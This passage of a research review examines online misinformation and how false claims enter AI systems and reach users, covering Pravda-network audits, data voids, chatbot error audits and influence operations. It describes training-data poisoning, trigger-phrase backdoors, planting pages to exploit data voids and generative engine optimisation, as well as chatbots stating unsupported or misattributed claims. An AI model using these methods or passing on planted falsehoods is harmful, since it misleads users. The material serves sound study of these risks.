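Sharing many posts is also different from having one's own posts shared widely. Pierri (2025), in *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, reports that around 800 verified "superspreaders" were responsible for 35% of daily reshares of vaccine misinformation on Twitter. To identify such accounts, researchers need to know whose post each person reshared, so they again have to guess the paths that posts took. When DeVerna and colleagues reconstructed the paths in their Twitter data, the most influential 5% of accounts overlapped by only about 10% with the list obtained by crediting every retweet to the original poster. On Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter, the overlap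 for the top 10% was only about a third. Researchers can count supersharers without guessing paths because the counts depend only on what each person posted.

Grinberg and colleagues also found that, once they set aside the heaviest sharers and consumers, people were about as likely to share a link they had been exposed to whether it came from a fake news source or a real one, provided that the source matched their politics. This appears to conflict with the 70% advantage for false claims. One explanation is that Vosoughi and colleagues compared individual claims, while Grinberg and colleagues compared publishers, whose output varies in accuracy. Much of the advantage of false claims may also come from the small group that Grinberg and colleagues set aside, but neither study can establish either explanation.

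### Exposure and belief in vaccine stories on Facebook

Data on shares do not show whether a claim changed anyone's mind. To study persuasion, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined Facebook's viewing figures with experiments in a 2024 *Science* paper on COVID-19 vaccines. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, they defined a story's impact as its exposure combined with its persuasive influence. They measured how 130 headlines affected people's intentions to get vaccinated, then used the results to estimate the effect of the other vaccine stories on Facebook.

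Vaccine stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading were more persuasive per view than unflagged ones. But they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or about 0.3%, according to figures from VaccineNation and MIT Sloan (2024). Many more people saw unflagged stories that still made vaccines look dangerous, often from mainstream outlets. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that these unflagged stories had an estimated 46 times the impact of the flagged ones. The unflagged stories lowered intentions to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which implies a drop of about 0.05 points from the flagged stories.

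The *Chicago Tribune* published an article with a headline about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, a death that federal health officials were investigating. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, more than 50 million Facebook users saw the article, over a fifth of the platform's users in the United States. It had more than six times as many views as all flagged content combined.

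Although the headline was accurate, a reader may have concluded that the vaccine had killed the doctor, or that such deaths were common. People can therefore form false beliefs from true statements, and a model that tracks only false statements won't account for these beliefs. In the experiments, the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk.

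The estimate is uncertain because people may pay more attention to a headline in a survey than while scrolling through Facebook, and their stated intentions to get vaccinated may not match what they do. The team's rough calculation that the unflagged content may have prevented about 3 million vaccinations also relies on an assumption about how intentions translate into behaviour. The comparison between flagged and unflagged stories is more reliable, because many of these errors would affect both. Unflagged stories also received so many more views that flagged stories would need to have been far more persuasive than the experiments suggested to have the same total effect.

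Fact-checkers may also have helped keep the flagged figure low, since Facebook reduced the reach of content they rated false. The result doesn't show how much harm the same stories would have done if nobody had flagged them.

### How much false content people see

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate greatly exaggerates exposure to false content. They mainly object to large numbers given without a denominator. For example, Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

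Data on shared links can also exaggerate people's exposure to unreliable sources. Among Facebook links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news websites, compared with 2.5% in representative data. Budak and colleagues mistakenly report that 6.7% of the political links people saw on Twitter in 2016 came from unreliable sources. Grinberg's study found that 6.7% of the political links people shared came from such sources, compared with 5.0% of those they saw.

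The exposure figure depends on the method of averaging. The 5.0% pools everyone's feeds, so a few people with very high exposure raise it. After Grinberg and colleagues removed outliers, the proportion in the average person's feed was 1.18%. They estimated that this person actually saw about ten links to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign.

Other studies used different denominators. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* examined tweets that linked to news outlets. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* searched 60 million tweets from around the 2017 French election for links that *Le Monde*'s fact-checking database listed as fake news, and found 4,888. The search would have missed any links that weren't in the database.

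| What the share is a share of | Fake or unreliable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets linking to news outlets, US, 2016 | 10% | *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* |
| Political links shared by a panel of US voters, 2016 | 6.7% | Grinberg and colleagues |
| Political links in all the panel's feeds combined | 5.0% | Grinberg and colleagues |
| Political links in the average panel member's feed | 1.18% | Grinberg and colleagues |
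| Visits to news sites, US, around the 2016 election | 5.9% | Budak and colleagues |
| Americans' whole media diet, including television | 0.1% | Budak and colleagues |
| All tweets in a political data set, France, 2017 | 0.008% | *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* |

These numbers do not contradict one another, and quoting any of them alone can mislead. The same applies to a dispute over twelve people whom campaigners had blamed for much of the vaccine misinformation on Facebook. Facebook replied in *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* (2021) that they accounted for only about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content. A small group can produce much of the false material on a topic and still account for very little of what people see about it. Facebook had an interest in reporting a low number, and its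 count covered the twelve people's own posts and websites but not other users' retellings of their claims.

Others think the threat is serious. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate among researchers and cites a commentary in *Nature* that calls online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Even if average exposure is low, misinformation can do serious harm if the few people with high exposure suffer or cause that harm, and one per cent of Facebook's American users is about 2.5 million people. Budak and colleagues accept this point and want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they consider the risk of real-world harm greatest.

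False beliefs about health can also hurt people who never saw the claim. In *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2025) combined Twitter data on vaccine misinformation with a simulated epidemic. When one misinformed contact was enough to make a person misinformed, 14% more of the population caught the disease than when it took twenty. This is a deliberately extreme bound, because the simulation gave misinformed people a 100% chance of transmitting the disease at each contact and everyone else 1%. It also assumed that exposure leads to belief and riskier behaviour, which is the hardest step to measure with field data.

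Field evidence is mixed on whether exposure to misinformation changes people's attitudes or behavior. Budak and colleagues cite research that found no association between exposure to Russian influence accounts in 2016 and changes in voters' attitudes. Pierri and colleagues report that places in the United States with more vaccine misinformation on Twitter had lower vaccination rates, after adjusting for politics and demographics. But people who already distrust vaccines may share more misinformation about them, which could produce the same correlation.

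On balance, the evidence supports Budak and colleagues' claim that the typical American rarely sees content from known fake news sites. It does not show that misleading content in general is rare, because their figures mostly cover publishers listed as unreliable. Such a list would not include the *Chicago Tribune*, even if it published a misleading story. Budak and colleagues also note that falsehoods often reach much larger audiences through politicians and mainstream media than they do directly online.

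The low figures may not hold elsewhere either, because nearly all of them come from the United States and Western Europe. In 2020, Facebook devoted only 13% of its work hours on false or misleading content to countries outside the United States, and Budak and colleagues expect people in less protected countries to see more such content. Twitter, now X, has also changed since 2020, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues caution that its supersharers may now be different people.

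## How false claims get into AI systems

A claim can get into an AI system even if few people read it. Pravda-en.com, an English-language site in a pro-Kremlin network, averaged only 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Yet seven of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested cited articles from the network. Such articles can enter through training or retrieval. These routes select text differently, so we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

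### From crawled page to training text

A developer usually starts with billions of crawled web pages and discards most of them. Software strips out menus and adverts, identifies the language, deletes duplicates and drops sites on blocklists. A classifier then scores the quality of what remains. The developer also decides how often each kind of text appears in training, so an encyclopedia article may appear several times and an average web page once or never.

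The steps used to filter training data rarely check whether a page is true. Quality scores depend largely on how a page is written, so a well-written false article can pass. Removing duplicates limits the effect of bulk publishing, because a thousand identical copies may count as one, but translations and rewritten versions often remain. Blocklists exclude only the sites that someone has listed. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers blocked the Pravda network. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda.

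A blocklist can also miss a false claim that is repeated on a site developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that the network's domains were cited in some Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, which X users write to add context to posts. If a Wikipedia article repeats a claim from a Pravda site, a developer who blocks that site still takes in the claim from Wikipedia, and probably gives it more weight. DFRLab documented the citations but did not show whether any model has learned a claim this way.

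### How much false text it takes

Two studies from 2025 found that small amounts of text can change a model, but they measured different changes. For one, published in *Nature Medicine*, researchers trained models on text in which they had replaced far less than 1% with medical misinformation. These models produced more harmful medical statements than models trained on the unaltered text but did about as well on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The models were small by commercial standards.

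Anthropic and its partners, including the UK's AI Security Institute, taught models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. A few hundred planted documents were enough for models of very different sizes, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger training set offers no protection. People had often assumed that an attacker needs a certain share of the training text, and would therefore have to plant twice as many documents if the text doubled.

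Teaching a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase is very different from teaching it a false belief. Nothing else in the training text showed the models how to respond to the phrase, whereas most false claims compete with true statements on the same subject. A few hundred pages might be enough to teach a model about an invented disease such as bixonimania but far too few to change its answers about measles. Neither study shows that a real campaign has altered a commercial model. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that large and diverse training sets may make models resistant, but its experiments barely test this idea because they varied the supposed author of a statement, not the training text.

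### How a question selects its pages

In retrieval, the wording of the question strongly affects which pages the model finds. The model turns the question into one or more search queries, often reusing the user's words. A search engine then ranks pages by how well they match the queries and by other factors, such as the site's reputation and the page's age. A distinctive name or number in the question narrows the results, because few pages contain it.

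Two questions from *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) differ in how much reliable coverage they match. "Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Ukraine?" matches years of news coverage and many fact-checks. "Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia?" matches little except the pages that make the claim. Reliable outlets seldom deny a story their readers have never heard, so a very specific question can easily land in a data void.

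Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, describe five ways to exploit such gaps, which Golebiewski and boyd had first identified for search engines:

| Kind of void | Why reliable pages are scarce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search before reporters have established the facts | The 2017 shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, which early posts falsely blamed on left-wing groups |
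| New term | The people spreading the claim coined the term | "Crisis actors", after mass shootings |
| Outdated term | Most publishers have stopped using it, but people still search for it | "Social justice", which hostile writers redefined |
| Split concept | Different words for one subject lead to separate sets of pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" in 2018 |
| Loaded question | Reliable pages don't address the question in those words | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

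Guerra and colleagues set up 56 voids and published one web page of their own in each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The chatbots used material from the planted page or linked to it in 31% of answers. The figure was 42% for pages on established sites or on new sites that the team had submitted to search engines by hand. Only 27% of the material that chatbots cited or used came with a warning. The user's tone and choice of chatbot made no large difference, although the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

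The 31% figure applies only when someone asks about the planted topic. Guerra and colleagues assumed that a forum post, a message or a friend had already prompted the user to look it up, so an attacker would still have to spread the term among people first. They also counted an attack as a success whenever the planted page appeared in an answer, even if the answer included doubts about it.

Publishers can use generative engine optimisation (GEO) to write pages that AI systems are more likely to retrieve and cite. Guerra and colleagues identified five features that help: accurate technical terms, an early summary, citations, statistics and safety advice. Careful publishers also use all five, so manipulative pages are hard to filter out by style.

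### The wristband that did not exist

In March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demonstrated generative engine optimization (GEO) with an invented product, the Apollo-9 smart wristband. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider bought GEO software on a shopping site and used it to publish fictitious specifications, customer reviews and expert endorsements. The claimed features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband, and three days later several chatbots did so without prompting.

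If "without prompting" means that users had not named the wristband, this went further than Guerra's experiment. The only information available about the Apollo-9 came from its inventor, but a question about wristbands in general also brings up real products with reviews, and the invented one would have had to compete with them. However, CCTV staged the demonstration for a consumer-rights programme, and China Media Project doesn't give the number of questions asked or the share of answers that recommended the product. The case therefore shows that the method can work, but not how reliably.

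Businesses already pay for the service. Three months cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients and guaranteed a top-three placement on any AI platform, but this is a sales pitch and weak evidence of what clients got.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

The most disputed case of false claims entering AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. In February 2025, the nonprofit warned that the network was probably aimed at AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

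The following month, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in which it put the same set of questions to ten chatbots and classified their answers. It wrote three prompts for each of 15 false claims that the network had spread. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumed that it was true, and a "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Analysts judged that 34% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

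On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 45, on 15 false claims | 13 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Yes-or-no questions |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
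| What counts as repeating or supporting | Stating the claim as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Answers that repeated or supported the claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two teams' figures for links to the network are fairly close, at 12% and 8%, but their figures for false answers differ almost sevenfold. The teams therefore disagree mostly about how the chatbots handled a claim, which depends heavily on how people ask and how analysts code the reply.

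The malign prompts account for much of the difference. NewsGuard gave the German broadcaster DW an unpublished figure of about 16% wrong answers to neutral or leading prompts. If that means 16% of the 300 answers to those prompts, about 48 were wrong. The other 103 or so false answers would have come from the 150 malign prompts, a rate of about 69%. Malign prompts test how easily a propagandist can use a chatbot to write propaganda. The answers are poor evidence of how often chatbots take in false claims, because the prompt itself can supply the claim.

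Leading questions probably explain some of the remaining difference. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim that he had, although the app had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which is easier to answer with no. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found a similar effect on the sources in 300 answers about the war in Ukraine. Sources tied to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% when the user demanded material for a fixed opinion. Only two links in the 300 answers led to the Pravda network.

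How the answers were coded matters less, but it still has an effect. If an answer reported a false claim as unverified, NewsGuard could count it as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues would not count it as supporting the claim. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists 20 answers that cited the network and presented the claim as unverified or as one side of conflicting reports. Counting all 20 as misinformation would raise their figure from 5% to about 10%. Other answers may have hedged without citing Pravda, so the full effect could be larger. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation, but under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that calls the claim misinformation counts as a debunk.

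Other differences are harder to judge. Six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots were not in the later test, and NewsGuard did not publish results for each chatbot. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard's report almost seven weeks after it came out, so developers could have fixed those answers by then. Rates in later audits range from under 10% in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) to about 70% in GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which concentrated on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

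### Data voids or grooming?

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations of Pravda sites better than grooming does. They argue that if grooming had worked, the sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. But all 34 citations came from questions about obscure claims, and none came from the three broad questions.

That pattern is real, but it rests on fewer than 416 separate cases, because each chatbot received each question eight times. All the citations came from five combinations of chatbot and question. Copilot produced 28 of the 34, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Five of the ten obscure questions drew no citations from any chatbot. How a chatbot searches and chooses its sources may therefore matter as much as the question. The team also did not measure how many reliable pages existed on each topic, so the existence of the voids is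 an inference.

Their explanation also accounts for the citations better than it does the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used Pravda links as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited the network. Gemini's answers could have come from training, pages it did not cite, other outlets or a wrong guess. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is unlikely, since several chatbots supported the same claims and none made up web addresses, but they say they can't rule it out.

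Data voids and grooming can also work together. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover many subjects that reliable outlets ignore, and its pages will do best where they have the least competition. If a grooming campaign mostly failed, we would therefore expect it to succeed only on obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas the network translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. This is evidence against careful targeting, but a publisher with automated translation has little need to choose its topics.

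NewsGuard's own explanation is close to theirs. Sadeghi (2025), an editor at the company, says in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots handle well-covered events such as the massacre in Bucha fairly reliably and fail where coverage is thin. One of her examples is Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine in January 2025. The name had appeared almost nowhere online except in reference to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, and several chatbots repeated the story.

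### What the audits can show about training and intent

NewsGuard's examples suggest that the false claims came through retrieval rather than training. In an audit that NewsGuard published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February, which was too recent to have come from training. NewsGuard also describes the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", although it warns about training too. Neither team ran the test needed to show an effect on training, which is to turn web search off and compare models trained with and without the network's pages.

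Even when a chatbot retrieves a false claim from a Pravda site and cites it, the chatbot might have repeated the claim without the network, because Pravda sites copy their stories and it could have found the original source. Sadeghi reports that in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains but still repeated the claims and cited other Russian propaganda sites instead.

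The evidence that the network's operators want to influence AI is circumstantial. NewsGuard points to the sites' tiny readership, their enormous output and their use of search engine optimisation. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a meeting there that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". Dougan's remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but he was not speaking for the network. Low readership and high output would also fit operators who mainly want to fill search results, or who have to impress their funders. Alyukov and colleagues note that people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. An audit of chatbots can't show what the operators intended, because the chatbots would give the same answers either way.

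NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers AI developers FAILSafe, a product that supplies data for debunking false claims and tracks the websites that spread them. Sadeghi describes the product in the same article in which she argues that developers need outside help. This interest is a good reason to want the full set of prompts and the results for each chatbot, which NewsGuard kept private, though it doesn't make the audit wrong. Alyukov and colleagues published their prompts and data and declared no competing interests.

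### Differences between languages

A question can fall into a data void in one language and not in another, because reliable coverage varies by language. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages in January 2025, they did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. She also describes tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

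Maristany de las Casas found little difference between five larger languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in both Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 in both French and German, a difference that could easily be due to chance. His questions dealt with well-covered subjects such as peace talks and refugees, so they were less likely to reveal gaps in coverage. Many of the Russian state-linked sources that chatbots cited in answer to Spanish and Italian questions were in English, so the language of the question doesn't fully determine where the pages come from.

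Language matters in training too. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared Google's Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had trained further, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian. They asked each model about ten Russian wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. A Ukrainian-oriented model showed the weakest resistance when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected the narratives most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the make-up of the training text, the languages it covered and the format of the prompts. Three adapted models are too few to separate those causes easily, but the result suggests that the country or community a model was built for is not a reliable guide to which false claims it has absorbed.

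## How AI systems pass false claims to people

A chatbot may repeat a false claim that somebody else published, make one up, or write one because a user asked for it. Whether it repeats a claim depends largely on what its search finds, and whether it makes one up depends largely on how the model turns its sources into an answer. When a propagandist asks for a fake article, the harm depends on where the article ends up.

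### Thirty questions about state propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. NPR analysed the AI summaries from all of these search engines except Yandex, which rarely produced any.

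NPR checked three things in each answer: whether it opened by correctly answering the question or challenging its premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR rated an answer a debunk if it did all three, a fail if it did none, and muddled otherwise.

On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. The researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all of them rejected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview. Meta AI did worse on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the claim had appeared in a video impersonating the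 magazine. Meta AI mentioned finding no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count such answers as debunks.

NPR compared AI answers with ordinary search results by counting only complete failures to challenge the narrative. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the narrative uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search results, but AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

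This comparison favours search engines, because a page of results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the claim, even a background article that never mentioned it. The user might still have clicked on a worse link. The chatbots did better anyway, which makes their advantage more convincing. The summaries were held to a stricter standard than the pages of results, which may partly explain why they did worse. Bing also showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 summaries.

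A Google spokesperson objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection gives some reason not to count muddled answers as failures, but it matters less for the comparison with search, which excluded those answers. The second is probably right, and it matters for estimating how many people receive false answers, but not for judging how well the systems handle these questions when people ask them.

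The test also had only thirty questions, so if a chatbot's true debunking rate were 75%, chance alone would typically move its score by about eight percentage points in either direction. Simply repeating the test would not show whether the systems have improved, because Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft.

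### Fake pictures and breaking news

NPR's narratives had often been online for weeks or months. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested claims much earlier, usually just before it published the first fact-check. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim. Its analysis, published that August, listed 39 major errors from the first five months.

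Of these errors, 33 came before Full Fact had published its article, and 27 of those concerned a picture or video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated image of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, while a Gemini model dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Other answers gave Tel Aviv as the location of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. The remaining six errors came after publication. Some models had by then corrected themselves, often citing the fact-check, while others kept giving the wrong answer. Grok corrected one false claim about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly added that he was not the mayor.

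Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI and Google both objected that the charity had used an API, which is meant for developers, instead of the products most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images. This is a serious objection, because a model that cannot see a picture may guess. Google reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could find fact-checks of the claims, so the result is weak evidence of what users would have seen in the first hours after the claims appeared.

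Models did better on settled subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, such as those about voter ID and asylum support, though some presented outdated rules as current.

### Why the error rates do not form a trend

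NewsGuard's monthly audits of ten chatbots provide the longest series of figures. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had given the chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts.

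The chatbots therefore became more likely to give both wrong and right answers. Debunks rose from 51% of responses to 65%. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline rise from 18% to 35%, although the prompts they had refused may have been harder. The headline figure is the relevant one for the spread of false claims, because a refusal gives the user nothing to repeat.

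NPR's test differs too much from the earlier tests in the series to show that the failure rate fell from 35% to about 25% by July 2026.

| | NewsGuard, August 2024 and 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Full Fact, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 false claims in the news | 15 state-backed narratives | Claims it was about to fact-check, many of them pictures or video |
| Prompts | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral and leading | Neutral |
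| Systems | 10 chatbots | 6 chatbots and 3 kinds of AI summary | 5 models, through an API |
| What counts against the system | Repeating the claim | A failed or muddled answer | Any major error, even on a side issue |
| Result | 18%, then 35% | About 25% for chatbots | 39 errors, no rate |

The choice of chatbots alone could account for much of the apparent improvement. Desmarais, in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reports NewsGuard's 2025 figures, which range from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. NPR did not test Pi or Perplexity, the two chatbots with the highest rates. NewsGuard's figures for five of the six chatbots NPR tested average about 28%.

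NewsGuard's malicious prompts matter even more, because they produced most of the false answers in its March 2025 audit of claims from the Pravda network. If 70% of them had also produced false answers in August 2025 (an invented figure, but close to the earlier one), the neutral and leading prompts would have done so only about 18% of the time. NPR's 25% would then suggest that the systems had got worse. But that conclusion would be no more reliable, because NPR's figure includes muddled answers.

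Similar numbers can also measure different things. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. NewsGuard's figure is almost the same, at 35%, but NewsGuard counted only the false claim it was testing, whereas Forum AI counted any factual error.

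### Claims without support in the cited sources

Audits that start from known false claims will miss the ones that AI systems invent. Researchers can look for these by comparing an answer with the sources it cites. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this for Google's AI summaries, which reach more than two billion people. They entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 summaries. Searches phrased as questions produced a summary 65% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches.

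The team used an LLM to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Of all claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed. In one contradiction, an overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page said the spacecraft would only loop around it. Because the overviews averaged 13 claims each, 58% of them had at least one unsupported claim.

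Many of these claims may still be true. One overview said that Coachella tickets were available on the site AXS, but none of its cited pages mentioned this. That information could have come from the model's training, from a page that Google retrieved but did not cite, or from a guess. Xu and colleagues also did not collect the text of social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly counted as unsupported, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the team downloaded them.

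The method can also miss false claims, because it counts a claim as supported if the overview accurately repeats it from a cited page. The 11% therefore measures how faithfully Google's system reports its sources, and it cannot be added to or compared with NewsGuard's figures. Xu and colleagues found that this faithfulness had little to do with how credible the sources were, so better sources alone would not solve the problem.

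The overviews were most faithful on health, where the cited pages supported 95% of claims, but the remaining errors can still matter. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical overviews, describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, although none of the cited pages recommended this. Readers often cannot use the citations to check such advice. The researchers could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements against a cited page, because the rest had no citation or the researchers could not retrieve a page needed to check them.

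A false claim that an AI system invents is probably less likely to spread than one already published online. Two people who word a question differently may get different invented claims, while a false story on many websites can reach both of them in the same form.

### Writing propaganda to order

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The first was a Russian campaign in Latin America, aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators ran a fake research centre and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees seem to have written much of the centre's published material themselves, but the operators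 used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A few of these fakes reached enough people that fact-checkers and officials publicly rejected them.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. One report described how they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching operation it had found, but people did the persuading and spreading, and ChatGPT's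 known role was writing reports about it.

The Iranian campaign relied more on AI-written text. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Since the same people used the same tool for both, the contrast suggests that where the text was published mattered more than the ability to produce it.

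Looking across the campaigns as a whole, OpenAI similarly concluded that operations that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. This fits its report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which found no significant increase in audience from the use of OpenAI's tools. LAist reported that Ben Nimmo, who investigated such campaigns for OpenAI, told reporters at the time that AI did not solve the problem of distribution. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise describes AI-enabled campaigns that mass-produced poor content and got minimal visible engagement.

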